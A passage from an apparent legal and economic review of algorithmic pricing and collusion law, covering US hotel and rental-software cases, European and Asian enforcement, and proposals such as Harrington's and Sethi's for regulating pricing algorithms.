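On self-interest, McKee wrote that the hotels could have kept rates high while occupancy fell only if each knew that the others would not undercut it. He wrote that this supported an inference of collusion and that "we can think of no other explanation".

But the judges had acknowledged another explanation shortly before, that sellers in a market with few firms may avoid cutting prices for fear that rivals will match the cut. The guests themselves described the Atlantic City market as highly concentrated, hard to enter and without good substitutes.

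The judges answered that casino hotels are different because an empty room also means lost gambling profit. That gives hotels a stronger incentive to cut rates, but it also makes a price war more expensive. The simulated market from the earlier sections shows how the two effects compare. Suppose every guest brings a hotel 0.20 of gambling profit on top of the room price. A hotel whose cost per room is 1 then sets prices as if its cost were 0.80.

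| | No gambling | 0.20 of gambling profit per guest |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.29 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 1.87 |
| Extra profit from undercutting a rival at the monopoly price, for one period | 22% | 27% |
| Discount factor above which the threat of a permanent price war deters undercutting | 0.39 | 0.38 |

Gambling revenue increases what a hotel gains at first by undercutting its rivals, but it also increases what the hotel could lose afterwards, so the patience that tacit collusion requires hardly changes. Hotels could therefore also have kept their rates high merely because they expected their rivals to match any cut, and that is lawful.

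Higher prices and more vacancies can have other innocent explanations. The Las Vegas guests had made a similar complaint, that Cendyn's software led hotels to rent fewer rooms at higher prices. The Ninth Circuit judges replied that a firm may choose profit over revenue. Calder-Wang and Kim likewise attribute software users' higher rents and extra vacancies during a recovery at least partly to better responses to the market.

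None of these explains well why the hotels changed course in 2018, after keeping rooms cheap through a decade of hardship. A sudden shift is better evidence than a high price, and here it came with allegations of shared data. So the decision to let the case proceed looks right, since the guests did not yet have to rule out independent pricing, even though the sentence about "no other explanation" is wrong.

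McKee noted that the guests will have a higher burden at the next stage of the case. If the hotels ask for judgment without a trial, the guests will face the demanding standard that the same court applied in *Valspar*. Evidence that the algorithm combined the hotels' private data will then matter much more than the price figures.

### Do the two circuits conflict?

| | Las Vegas | Atlantic City |
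|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the hotels | Guests dropped this claim on appeal | Guests' main claim |
| Rivals' confidential data in the recommendations | Not alleged | Alleged |
| Acceptance of recommendations | 90%, according to Cendyn's advertising | 90% |
| Overrides | Staff needed permission | Staff needed permission, and Cendyn discouraged and scored overrides |
| Result on appeal | Dismissal affirmed | Dismissal reversed |

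In *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026), the law firm Arnold & Porter calls the two decisions largely reconcilable, because the Third Circuit relied on allegations that the Ninth Circuit had treated as relevant but missing. Morgan Lewis likewise notes in *Cornish-Adebiyi* (2026) that only the licences were at issue before the Ninth Circuit. The opinions support this reading. Judge Bea wrote that hotels would undoubtedly break the law if they agreed among themselves to follow a third party's recommendations, which is what the Atlantic City guests allege.

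The judges differ on what to infer from a high acceptance rate and from a shift towards selling fewer rooms at higher prices. The Third Circuit and the Nevada trial judge also disagree about the rim, and Williams had followed the Nevada judge's reasoning. No appeal court has reviewed the Nevada ruling on that point.

Goerlich, Powell and colleagues (2026), in *Third Circuit Reinstates Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Casino-Hotels*, suggested that the Atlantic City decision could lead to Supreme Court review. The two appeal courts answered different questions, however, which anyone seeking review would have to overcome. Meanwhile, the Third Circuit has sent the case back to New Jersey (A&O Shearman, *Third Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Algorithmic Price-Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Casino-Hotels*, 2026).

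### RealPage: shared data and a one-sided program

Tenants sued RealPage, which makes rent-setting software, and landlords that used it. In 2023 a federal judge in Tennessee refused to dismiss the main group's claims. He thought the rule of reason should apply, so those tenants would have to prove harm in the market as well as an agreement.

The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six landlords as defendants in January 2025. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) divides the price-related allegations into two kinds of agreement. The government alleged that landlords agreed to share confidential data, such as new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts, which RealPage's AIRM and YieldStar programs used to recommend rents to competing landlords. It alleged that landlords also agreed to use software that both they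 and RealPage knew would align their pricing. It also alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where competing landlords discussed pricing strategies.

The allegation about alignment rested partly on rules that RealPage wrote into its software and called guardrails. The programs calculated a price floor and a price ceiling from competitors' data. They would not recommend a rent below the floor, but they would recommend one above the ceiling. Suppose the floor is $1,800 and the ceiling is $2,200, and a building's own best rent is $1,700 in half of all months and $2,300 in the other half. The program recommends $1,800 and $2,300, so the average recommendation is $2,050 instead of $2,000. The increase comes from a rule that a person chose, and an investigator can find such a rule by reading the code or comparing inputs with outputs.

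In November 2025 RealPage agreed to settle. The main terms are:

- When the software recommends a rent, it may use only that landlord's own confidential data and public data, with narrow exceptions.
- RealPage may train its models on landlords' confidential data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from leases still in force.
- RealPage may not pay or pressure landlords to accept recommendations, or impede them from overriding one.
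- The software must allow rents to fall below the floor by the same percentage as they may rise above the ceiling, and each landlord sets that percentage.
- RealPage may not hold discussions among landlords about pricing strategies, or about market trends based on confidential data.
- A monitor will check compliance for three years, and the government may inspect the source code.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the judgment against RealPage in May 2026, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). It lasts seven years, though the government can end it after four. RealPage consented without a trial or any admission, and the judgment does not count as evidence of a violation in the tenants' private suits. The landlords have been settling too. MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026) reports that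 LivCor will pay nine states $7 million. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a judgment that the government proposed against another landlord, Willow Bridge, in July 2026.

The settlement is a negotiated agreement, so it cannot prove that RealPage's customers colluded, but it does show what the government most wanted to stop. Competing landlords may keep using the same program, provided it no longer draws on their current private data or favours rent increases over cuts. Whether rents will fall is uncertain. A program that uses only public rents could still give weight to other landlords' profits, which is the source of the harm in Calder-Wang and Kim's model, although the terms would make this harder.

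### Yardi: the strictest rule, then a look inside the software

Yardi, another vendor of rent-setting software, has faced claims like those against RealPage. In *Duffy v. Yardi Systems* (2024), a federal judge in Washington state let the tenants proceed on a per se theory, the strictest antitrust standard. He saw Yardi's marketing as an invitation to landlords to act together, which they had plausibly accepted by giving Yardi their confidential data and using its software. He treated price fixing through a program like any other price fixing, however new the method. If the tenants prove the agreement, they will not have to show that it raised rents.

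A California state court reached the opposite result in a similar case against Yardi in 2025. By then the two sides had exchanged evidence, including the source code, so the court could consider how the program produced its recommendations. It ruled for Yardi because the evidence showed that the program did not use one landlord's confidential data to advise another.

The two rulings are consistent, since the Washington judge had to assume the fact that the California court found to be missing. They show how much a software case can change once someone examines the software. They also suggest caution about the Atlantic City case, in which the guests' claims about the data are still unproven.

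### Why shared data persuades judges

Holland & Knight (2026) sees a consensus emerging among American courts. A complaint can survive if the plaintiffs allege that competitors gave a vendor confidential information and that its algorithm pooled that information to recommend prices. Without that allegation, courts dismiss the claim that the competitors agreed. The dismissed cases mostly fit this pattern. Morrison Foerster's *Algorithmic “Collusion” Theories* (2025) covers several, including a July 2025 ruling on hotel software called IDeaS, in which the guests had not alleged any use of rivals' confidential data.

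Judges have good reasons to care whether a vendor shares competitors' confidential data. They already look for communication, and a vendor that passes on the substance of rivals' secrets is at least carrying messages between them. Sharing secrets is also hard to explain as ordinary caution in a market with few sellers. A hotel may keep its rates up because it fears a price war, but that fear gives it no reason to let competitors benefit from its occupancy figures. The Third Circuit cited a 2011 article by William Kovacic and co-authors that calls some exchanges of information between competitors a "super plus factor". It also used a test from Maureen Ohlhausen, a former acting head of the Federal Trade Commission, who suggested imagining a man named Bob in place of the algorithm. If Bob may not collect every competitor's confidential pricing plans and then tell them all what to charge, a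 program probably may not either.

The test is easy to apply, which may be why courts like it, but it can err in both directions. Pooled data may serve only to improve forecasts, and better forecasts do not always help sellers collude. The Third Circuit cited a 2019 article by Jeanine Miklós-Thal and Catherine Tucker, which found that accurate predictions make undercutting more tempting when demand is high. The test could also miss a vendor that gave every customer the same rule for matching price increases, using only public prices. Customers who adopted the rule because their rivals had would be close to a cartel, but the case would involve no confidential data. A plaintiff would then need other evidence of a common plan, such as the vendor's sales pitch.

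None of these cases depended on a program that had learned to collude by itself. Topkins and his co-conspirators instructed their software, RealPage's staff wrote the guardrails, and the hotel cases were about who shared what information with whom. The Third Circuit discussed machine learning at some length, but mainly to explain why hotels that adopted the software years apart could still have colluded later. Nobody forced one seller's price down to see how the others' programs would respond, and no judge asked whether a high price was a best response or a mistake.

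The guests in Atlantic City may now be able to run their own experiment, in which an expert with access to the software recalculates each hotel's recommended rates without its competitors' private data. If the rates barely changed, the guests' central allegation would be hard to sustain. If the rates fell, the guests would have shown that the data raised them, but they would still need to show that the hotels had a common plan to use the data. This experiment would help them more than a deviation test, which by itself could reveal only tacit collusion.

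## How authorities in Europe and elsewhere have weighed the evidence

In the American software cases, plaintiffs had to show that competing sellers had agreed with each other. European authorities have an easier task in principle, because a concerted practice requires only that firms knowingly cooperate, without any commitment. A case about a Lithuanian travel booking system tested how much each firm has to know.

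### A message in a booking system

Eturas ran an online booking system that travel agencies licensed for their own websites. Its contracts gave it no power to change the agencies' prices. On 25 August 2009 its director sent at least one agency an email titled "Vote", asking whether to reduce the online discount from 4% to between 1% and 3%. Two days later, the system's administrator sent at least two agencies a message through the internal mailbox, announcing that any discount above 3% would drop to 3% from two o'clock that afternoon and that this would help to preserve their commission. Agencies could still offer larger discounts, but only with extra technical steps.

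In 2012 Lithuania's competition authority found that Eturas and 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice. It reasoned that an agency that kept using the system without objecting could expect the others to keep to the 3% discount cap as well. Some agencies replied that they had never read the message, and some had sold nothing through the system. The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania asked the European Court of Justice what it could presume about them.

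In the January 2016 judgment, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, the judges left the standard of proof to national law, within limits. Because of the presumption of innocence, a court cannot infer that an agency should have known about a message merely because someone sent it.

| What the evidence shows about an agency | What a court may conclude |
|---|---|
| The administrator sent it the message, and nothing more | Nothing about whether it knew |
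| The administrator sent the message, and other objective and consistent evidence suggests that the agency knew | It knew from the day of sending, unless it can show, for example, that it never received or opened the message |
| It knew, did not object and kept selling | It took part in the concerted practice |
| It knew, but objected to the administrator, told the authorities or regularly gave discounts above 3% | It has rebutted the presumption |
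| The software capped its discounts, but nothing shows that it knew | It did not take part, unless other evidence shows that it tacitly agreed |

Under an older rule, a firm that sits through a cartel meeting without objecting is considered to encourage the others to continue and to make the cartel harder to discover. The judges applied the same reasoning to agencies that read the message and said nothing. Normally a firm must distance itself publicly, but an agency could not tell which competitors had received the message, so a clear objection to the administrator was enough.

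The Supreme Administrative Court of Lithuania then examined the evidence against each agency separately, asking whether the agency had admitted knowing about the cap or had reduced its discount after learning about it (*SACL has rendered a decision in the travel agencies' case*, 2016). The court lifted the fines on agencies that had objected and on those whose knowledge the authority had not proved. Agencies that knew and said nothing remained liable, as did Eturas.

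Neither court needed to know whether holidays had become more expensive. The identical 3% discounts did not decide the case, because the software would have capped the discounts even of an agency that never opened its mailbox. Shared software can therefore make parallel prices weaker evidence of cooperation, because it can produce them without the firms' knowledge.

The ruling would apply easily to a vendor that emailed all its hotel customers to say its program would stop undercutting other customers. A hotel that read the email, did not object and kept using the program would be in the same position as the silent travel agencies. If the program learned by itself to stop undercutting other customers, there would be no message, and an authority would need other evidence that the hotels were knowingly cooperating.

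### The emails behind a matching rule

Trod, the British retailer that admitted fixing poster prices in the United States, had a similar arrangement at home with GB eye, which both supplied it and competed with it on Amazon's UK site. *Case 50223* (2016), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), traces the arrangement through the two companies' emails.

Trod had complained that GB eye was undercutting its own customers. In March 2011 a GB eye employee responded by competing less on price, and orders fell from 416 one Monday to 231 the next. Holding back alone was losing GB eye orders, so the employee asked Trod to do the same. On 25 March the employee told colleagues that Trod had "agreed not to undercut us on Amazon" and that GB eye would reciprocate.

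GB eye first tried this by hand on 30 products, but it had too many listings to track, so it bought repricing software. The software normally undercut the cheapest rival by 25 pence. The employee entered Trod's seller number under a rule that matched Trod's price whenever Trod was the cheapest. Trod already had repricing software and put GB eye on its "ignore list", which exempted GB eye from Trod's usual undercutting rules.

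Both companies could still respond to other sellers' prices. If Trod charged £3.99 and a third seller charged £3.75, GB eye's program would set its price at £3.50. By mid-April GB eye was charging the same as Trod on 99% of its listings.

The CMA found that the infringement lasted from March 2011 until at least July 2015. It fined Trod £163,371 and granted GB eye immunity for reporting the cartel (CMA, 2016).

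The software settings alone would have been poor evidence, because under the wood pulp ruling a seller may decide on its own to match a rival. The emails showed that each company had adopted its setting in return for the other's.

They also document a reward-punishment scheme. In April 2011 a Trod manager, annoyed that GB eye's prices were still too low, threatened to take it off the ignore list and "sell all of your posters at a loss". In September 2012 the manager removed GB eye from the list, assuming that GB eye's software was broken, and asked to be told when it was fixed.

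At least some of the apparent cheating was probably accidental. GB eye suspected that its program reacted to third sellers faster than Trod's did. An investigator with only price data would have seen prices fall and recover without knowing whether this was punishment. The CMA did not need to prove punishment, because the promise not to undercut was itself the infringement.

Pricing software can also spread a price increase among sellers that have no agreement with each other. In 2018 the European Commission fined four consumer electronics makers for fixing the resale prices of online retailers. According to Mondaq's *Europe steps up antitrust enforcement against algorithmic pricing*, the manufacturers used monitoring tools to detect price cuts, then threatened or sanctioned the retailers that made them. Many retailers used programs that followed competitors' prices, so when a manufacturer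 made one low-priced retailer raise its price, the others' prices rose automatically. The manufacturer and that retailer had made an illegal agreement, but the retailers whose programs followed the increase may have done nothing wrong.

### Airline fares in India

In the airline inquiries, authorities had parallel fares and pricing software but no emails like Trod's. India's competition authority looked into the matter after the secretariat of the lower house of parliament asked in 2014 whether there was evidence of an airline cartel. On four busy routes from Delhi, it found fairly stable market shares, similar costs and almost identical final fares. It thought this was enough to order an investigation, but not enough to find that a cartel existed.

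The Competition Commission of India closed the case with its order *In Re* (2021), which reports that investigators found large shifts in market share. Between 2010–11 and 2015–16, IndiGo's national share rose from 21.7% to 38.7%, while Jet Airways' fell from 32.5% to 22.7%. The investigators thought a cartel would have kept shares stable, and they attributed the similar fares to airlines watching each other's public prices in real time.

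In 2016 the Commission sent the investigators back to examine the software. They found that the programs forecast demand and sorted seats into fare levels called buckets, which competitors could not see. Staff at each airline made the final fare decisions. The Commission found no communication between the airlines and closed the case in February 2021. It held that parallel conduct breaks Indian law only if it results from competitors exchanging information or from other collusion.

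Its other reasons were weaker. Changing market shares are good evidence that airlines did not divide up customers, but airlines can keep fares high together while the one that adds the most flights gains passengers. Human control over fares makes it unlikely that the programs colluded on their own, but the staff could still have colluded. The detailed check of fare buckets covered only three airlines, with one morning flight each on three dates. Air India said it could not provide the data, and Jet Airways had shut down.

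The Commission also wrote that there was no pattern of parallel pricing, although its investigators had called parallel prices the "natural outcome" of airlines monitoring each other. This inconsistency did not affect the result, because under the Commission's test parallel fares would not have been enough to prove collusion.

A second Indian case concerned fares during protests by the Jat community in February 2016. According to The Free Press Journal's *CCI closes case against airlines on fare spike during 2016 Jat stir*, investigators analysed 338 flights and found no parallel pricing. The Commission closed the case for lack of evidence. SCC Online reports that it also warned of a general risk that widespread use of pricing algorithms could make collusion easier without any agreement or human contact.

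### Flights to the Italian islands

Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, first investigated Christmas fares to Sicily as a possible cartel between easyJet, ITA Airways, Ryanair and Wizz Air. It closed that case without finding evidence of price fixing (Aviation Week, *Italy Antitrust Body Sees No Evidence Of Sicily Air Ticket Price Fixing*). A 2023 law had made fare levels a factor in deciding whether to open proceedings, as AGCM (2023) explained at a hearing that December. High fares could therefore help start a case, but the authority still had to find that the airlines had coordinated.

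In November 2023 the AGCM also began a wider inquiry into pricing algorithms on routes to Sicily and Sardinia. It was concerned that software that processes more information and reacts faster might help airlines reach or maintain collusive prices. Its final report, *Algoritmi di prezzo nel trasporto aereo passeggeri sulle rotte nazionali* (2025), drew on more than 20 million ticket prices.

The average one-way fare in 2023 was about €70, and around 80% of passengers paid less than €100. But just before Christmas, more than half of the passengers flying to Sicily paid over €150. On the same days, most passengers leaving Sicily paid low fares, which suggests the peaks came from heavy demand in one direction. The airlines added that they plan capacity months ahead and cannot easily move aircraft, because demand peaks on all their routes at once.

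The AGCM found no collusion in how the algorithms worked or in the fares themselves. It gave several reasons:

- The airlines' systems differed in their rules, their inputs and how often staff intervened.
- All the systems still essentially assigned seats to fare classes that managers had defined in advance, although several airlines were testing machine learning.
- Average fares on the same market could differ by as much as 80% between airlines.
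- Airlines had entered and left these concentrated markets, and their relative positions had changed over the years.
- Fares on comparable island routes followed similar patterns.

The comparison with other routes offers limited reassurance, because the AGCM found that each airline used the same system on all its routes. If the systems kept fares high everywhere, the comparison routes would be affected too. A gap of 80% between a budget airline and a traditional one does not rule out collusion either, because sellers of different products can collude at different prices. Evidence that the systems differed is more useful, since it makes a shared pricing rule unlikely. It is less informative about whether different programs, or the people using them, had learned to avoid undercutting each other.

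The inquiry also turned up data that could support a better test. Some airlines offered two or more prices for the same flight at the same time and assigned customers to them at random. The AGCM examined this mainly as a question of fair treatment, but an auditor could use such experiments to estimate what an airline would have earned at other prices, as Hartline and colleagues' regret audit requires.

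### Rental software and electricity offers in Canada

Canada's Competition Bureau investigated whether RealPage or Yardi had harmed competition through their rent-setting software. It closed the case in November 2025 because landlords did not use the tools widely enough to harm competition substantially. Norton Rose Fulbright describes such software as combining customers' competitively sensitive data with supply and demand figures, the feature American judges have found most suspicious.

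The Bureau based its decision to close the case on the effect on the market, because harm to competition matters in a civil investigation into abuse of dominance and anticompetitive collaboration. In a price-fixing prosecution, by contrast, two small firms that agree on prices can break the law without affecting the wider market. The Bureau's decision therefore does not show that the landlords set rents independently.

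The reason is economically sound. Under the formula White House economists used for American rents, coordinated software covering only 5% of apartments would raise rents by less than 1%.

Power companies in Alberta's wholesale electricity market offer blocks of electricity at different prices every hour. The grid operator used to publish all the offers shortly after the hour, with prices and quantities but without names. In 2013 the Market Surveillance Administrator, which polices the market, argued that suppliers could still identify one another from distinctive patterns in their offers, and it suspected that they were doing so.

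If one company always ended its prices in 37 cents, its competitors could pick out its offers from the anonymous list and see within minutes whether it was still pricing high. Colluding sellers need this information to decide whether to keep their own prices up, and publishing the offers anonymously was supposed to keep it from them.

A pattern such as prices ending in 37 cents is more suspicious than a high price, because a company gains very little from it unless somebody recognises it, whereas a high price may earn more by itself. But the pattern may also come from habit or from how a trader's spreadsheet rounds numbers. It would be much stronger evidence of collusion if it appeared only when prices were high, or if competitors changed their offers after seeing it.

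The economists David Brown, Andrew Eckert and Jimmy Lin later found that some large suppliers' offers did follow patterns that could have identified them. In 2017 Alberta's utilities commission ordered the grid operator to stop publishing the report, which did not require a finding that the companies had agreed to use the information in it.

### What authorities say about programs that learn

No authority has yet had to decide a case in which independent programs learned to collude, but several have explained how they would approach one. In November 2019, the French and German competition authorities distinguished three situations in their joint study, *Algorithms and Competition*. Firms might use software to carry out an existing cartel, coordinate through a shared supplier, or each use their own program without contacting the others.

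The authorities thought the ordinary rules could deal with cartels and shared suppliers. They considered it an open question whether independent programs would learn to collude outside simulations, and saw no immediate need to change the law. They suggested that investigators start with a firm's documents about the purpose of its algorithm. If those were not enough, investigators could read the code, run it on past or simulated data, or compare it with other algorithms.

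The CMA's 2021 paper, *Algorithms*, similarly treated autonomous collusion as a real concern but noted how little evidence came from actual markets. Much of the paper is about how to investigate, including collecting prices with automated browsers and testing a firm's system directly.

The CMA returned to the subject in a March 2026 post. According to the summary in Paul, Weiss' *Enforcement on Algorithmic Pricing Starts to Bite in Europe* (2026), the CMA said that programs that react predictably to the market might learn to follow a price leader and punish rivals that undercut it. Such programs would meet the economic definition of collusion, but the CMA acknowledged that cartel law would be hard to apply to them, because illegal collusion requires a common understanding between businesses. It could instead use its separate powers to investigate a whole market, which do not depend on an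 infringement.

Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is responsible for its pricing algorithm as it would be for an employee or a consultant working under its direction, so it cannot blame the software for an illegal price. Firms may generally use public data to set prices. But if they feed competitors' sensitive information into a shared tool, they may be exchanging that information illegally, and if they deliberately adopt a common algorithm to coordinate their behaviour, they are usually running a cartel.

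The guidelines also note that algorithms can help competitors detect price cuts quickly and punish them more effectively, especially where firms interact often and sell similar products. Like the conditions in *Airtours*, these factors are reasons to expect collusion to last. The guidelines do not say that such factors replace proof of concertation.

At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries that advises governments on policy, a 2023 paper on algorithmic competition reviewed the simulations and the early market evidence. The paper, too, treated this evidence as grounds for concern and further work, and did not propose that an authority could infer an infringement from high margins or from algorithms having learned to punish price cuts.

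MLex reports that McCallum, a Commission official, put the position more boldly at a conference in Washington, saying that EU law allows the Commission to pursue algorithmic collusion because it does not have to show an "agreement". That is correct, and it would help in a case like Eturas, where the agencies had only read a message, but much less against two sellers whose programs had access only to each other's public prices. The Commission would still have to show knowing cooperation, which the wood pulp ruling makes hard to infer from prices alone.

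### Investigations since 2025

In July 2025 a senior competition official at the European Commission confirmed that it was conducting several cartel investigations involving algorithmic pricing, according to Mondaq. McCallum said that a large-scale exercise had produced "what look to be some red flags" in pricing. The Commission had not made any of the investigations public by March 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether the red flags are parallel prices, shared software or something closer to contact between firms.

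The CMA opened a case on 2 March 2026 into suspected information sharing through algorithms in the hotel sector. The law firm Paul, Weiss compares it to the American property cases. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 gave the CMA the power to test algorithms directly. In principle, it could run a deviation test on a hotel's program, and the program's response might help it decide what to ask the hotels.

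Paul, Weiss also list Dutch and Italian investigations of airlines' dynamic pricing, and a German decision that prohibited a major online platform from using algorithms to influence the prices of independent sellers. The German authority treated the platform's conduct as an abuse of dominance, so it had to show dominance and abuse, but not an agreement between the affected sellers.

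## Proposals and laws that change what must be proved

Unlike the German platform, two ordinary sellers whose programs learn to keep prices high are usually not dominant, and if they have no contact with each other, cartel law does not apply to them either. Lawyers were arguing about whether it should apply in such cases long before sellers used pricing software.

### The dispute over tacit collusion

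In 1962 the Harvard law professor Donald Turner argued that section 1 of the Sherman Act should not cover tacit collusion. He conceded that tacit collusion could count as an agreement, since people can agree by actions as well as words, but he objected that courts had no sensible remedy for it.

Turner's example, which Farrell quotes in *Oligopoly Problem, Trigger Strategies and Coordinated Effects*, has three producers of equal size. If one doubles its sales by cutting its price, the other two each lose half of theirs and are bound to react. In a market with a hundred producers, each of the others would lose about 1% and might not notice. A producer in the three-producer market that keeps its price up is still seeking the most profitable price, as every seller does, but it has to take its rivals' reactions into account.

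A court could order such a producer to ignore those reactions, which no sensible manager could do, or tell it what to charge, which would make the court a price regulator. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals judge, gave much the same reason in 1988 for leaving tacit collusion alone.

Richard Posner, who later decided the text message case, replied to Turner in 1969. He compared tacit collusion to a newspaper advertisement offering $10 for the return of a lost dog. Whoever returns the dog accepts the offer without saying anything, and he argued that a seller that follows a rival's price increase does the same. *Solving the Oligopoly Problem* summarises his proposal to detect tacit collusion with economic evidence and punish it with the ordinary penalties of section 1. By 2015, as a judge, he was refusing to do that, which Hylton calls a "virtual volte-face".

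Kaplow took up Posner's earlier position in *Direct versus Communications-Based Prohibitions on Price Fixing* (2011) and developed it into a book in 2013. He would prohibit coordinated high prices however the sellers arrived at them, because the harm depends on how high the prices are and how long they last. He answers Turner that the law can penalize high prices without courts ordering sellers to charge particular prices. In the simulated market, each seller earns 0.115 more per period at the monopoly price than at the competitive benchmark. If courts caught one such pair in three, fining each seller more than 0.345 for each period of high prices would make the high price unprofitable.

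Kaplow also argues that the present rule makes courts read some evidence backwards, which he calls the paradox of proof. Suppose a court is certain that sellers in two markets are coordinating. The first market has two sellers who can see each other's prices instantly. Coordination in such a market happens without talking nine times out of ten, so the chance that these sellers talked is 10%. The second market has six sellers with partly hidden prices. Coordination there happens without talking only twice in ten, so the chance that they talked is 80%. A court looking for communication would condemn the six sellers and clear the two, although coordination is easier for the two and probably does more harm.

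The serious objection to Kaplow's rule, as he recognises, is that courts would sometimes misjudge demand and fine sellers for competing.

Harrington describes how competing sellers might protect themselves if parallel price changes could convict them. When costs fall for everyone, they would normally cut their prices together, but one might delay its cut to look independent. Frequent wrong verdicts also weaken deterrence. If verdicts were random, a firm would run the same risk whether or not it colluded, so it might as well collude. Kaplow replies that the present rule doesn't avoid the problem, because a court without direct evidence still has to infer from the market that prices are coordinated, and then has to guess how the sellers coordinated them.

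### A list of prohibited programs

In 2018, Harrington proposed making certain pricing algorithms illegal in themselves. He accepts the courts' caution about human sellers but argues that it does not apply to software, because courts can in principle observe its strategy. A plaintiff could prove a violation without evidence of communication, either by reading the code or by testing what prices the program sets under different market conditions. The remedy would also be simpler, because removing a kind of response from a program is easier than making a manager forget it. Firms could regularly test their own programs for compliance.

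The proposal works only if the features that support collusion differ from those that make pricing software useful. Harrington thinks they mostly do. Software helps a firm estimate demand, find its best price, react quickly to changes and charge customers different prices. None of these requires the software to reward or punish a rival, and some make collusion harder, because price experiments disturb a stable high price and personalized prices are hard for rivals to monitor.

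He is much less certain about what to put on the list. He suggests a research programme with three steps:

1. Run many learning algorithms in simulated markets and record which ones reach high prices.
2. Look for properties that their pricing rules have and that the rules of competing programs lack.
3. Ban those properties, run the simulations again, and check that high prices become rarer and that competitive prices stay as they were.

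The second step sorts programs by their prices, not by whether they punish rivals, so it could also pick out programs that charge too much by mistake. Catching those programs may be desirable, but the list would then include programs that aren't collusive. There is already reason for caution about the third step, because prices stayed high when Courthoud stopped programs from seeing their rivals' prices.

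Harrington's leading candidate for the list is price matching, because he thinks it is a feature of collusion but not of competition. This is true of the simulated market, where the most profitable response to a rival's price is almost never the same price. It is less clear when shops sell identical products, since a shop may have to match a cheaper rival to sell anything. A seller could also easily avoid a ban by pricing one penny below its rival.

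Harrington judges a list by its likelihood ratio, the probability that it catches a collusive program divided by the probability that it catches a competitive one. Suppose a list catches 90% of collusive programs and 10% of competitive ones, a ratio of 9, and one program in twenty is collusive. Out of 1,000 programs, it would catch 45 that collude and 95 that compete. To catch no more competitive programs than collusive ones, it would have to catch fewer than 5% of the competitive programs.

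Another difficulty is that a learning program keeps changing, so the copy an investigator tests may no longer follow the rule that produced last year's prices. Harrington hopes the relevant properties will be fairly stable.

### Whether algorithms solve the problems of proof and remedy

Harrington thought that the existing Sherman Act did not cover programs that learn to collude by themselves. Sethi argued in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* (2026) that it does. In Sethi's view, tacit collusion between people is already concerted action that restrains trade. Courts tolerate it only because they cannot reliably tell it from competition (the problem of proof) and cannot forbid it without controlling prices or hiding them from customers (the problem of remedy). Sethi argued that pricing algorithms remove both obstacles, so using a collusive one should count as an unlawful "tacit agreement".

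Sethi's precedent is a case the US government brought against airlines in the early 1990s. The airlines had announced future fares through a shared database, using codes that rivals could interpret but travellers could not. The 1994 settlement stopped the coded signals but let the airlines keep publishing their fares. Sethi would similarly ban the collusive part of an algorithm and allow the rest, with a different test and remedy for each of three situations.

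| Situation | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A person wrote the collusive rule | Experts read the code | Delete the rule |
| The program learned the rule | Force a price cut in a simulation and look for punishment | Limit the program's memory, or penalise collusion in training |
| Rivals use one vendor's program | Check whether users' prices rise as more firms adopt it | End the users' contracts with the vendor |

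Sethi's claim that banning such practices "generates no error costs" is too strong, because each test can condemn programs that are not colluding. One of Sethi's clear examples of a collusive rule sets the price at 0.998 times the rival's price. If two sellers in the simulated market took turns applying this rule, starting from the monopoly price, their prices would fall below the competitive benchmark after 134 moves. The rule can still soften competition against a slower rival, because that rival gains little from a price cut that the program immediately beats. Reading the code would reveal the rule but not which of these effects it has.

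For programs that learn, Sethi relies on the test that Calvano and his co-authors used in 2020, which forces a price cut, and treats the price war that follows as proof that the programs had not failed to optimise. The audit of 1,024 pairs contradicts this, because nearly all its pairs showed the price war although 94% of the programs had a better plan available. The test can also clear programs that charge high prices whatever their rivals do. Programs that collude with their training partners may compete with programs they did not train with, so a court would need both sellers' programs, not just a copy of one.

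The memory limit has a similar weakness. Sethi would stop a program from using the history of its rivals' prices but let it respond to current or recent ones. The programs in the 2020 study could punish a price cut while remembering only the previous period's prices. A stricter limit would prevent punishment but might not lower prices, because other simulated programs reached high prices with no memory.

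Sethi uses the vendor test from Harrington's later work and says that users' prices should rise with adoption only if the vendor is coordinating them. But software that serves each landlord separately may also recommend higher rents as more landlords adopt it. Calder-Wang and Kim avoided this problem by comparing explicit models of joint and independent pricing.

Sethi's legal theory is more convincing than the tests. If the law should prohibit harmful conduct that firms can easily avoid, it is hard to see why a firm should escape liability because its program overcharges by mistake. The regret audit, which checks for missed profits whatever their cause, would fit this theory better than a search for punishment. But it would move the law far from anything a judge would recognise as an agreement.

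### What California and New York have enacted

Legislators have so far made more modest changes. California's AB 325, signed on 6 October 2025, amended the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Cleary Gottlieb, *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing*, 2026). The statute covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more persons use and that relies on competitors' data to recommend, set or "otherwise influence" prices or other commercial terms (Troutman Pepper Locke, *Algorithmic Accountability*). The law makes no exception for public data.

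AB 325 makes three changes:

- Nobody may use or distribute such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy or other agreement that restrains trade.
- Nobody may use or distribute one if they coerce another person into adopting the price or term it recommends.
- A complaint need only make a conspiracy plausible. It need not include "facts tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

The first change adds little, since a price-fixing conspiracy was already illegal whatever tools it used. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Cartwright Act* (2025), describes the change as a clarification.

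The rule on coercion goes further because it requires no agreement between competitors. The statute does not define coercion, but Alston & Bird (2025) point to legislative materials suggesting that it covers penalties for firms that decline a recommended price. A vendor that only scores its customers on how often they override its advice, as Cendyn allegedly did in Atlantic City, would be a borderline case.

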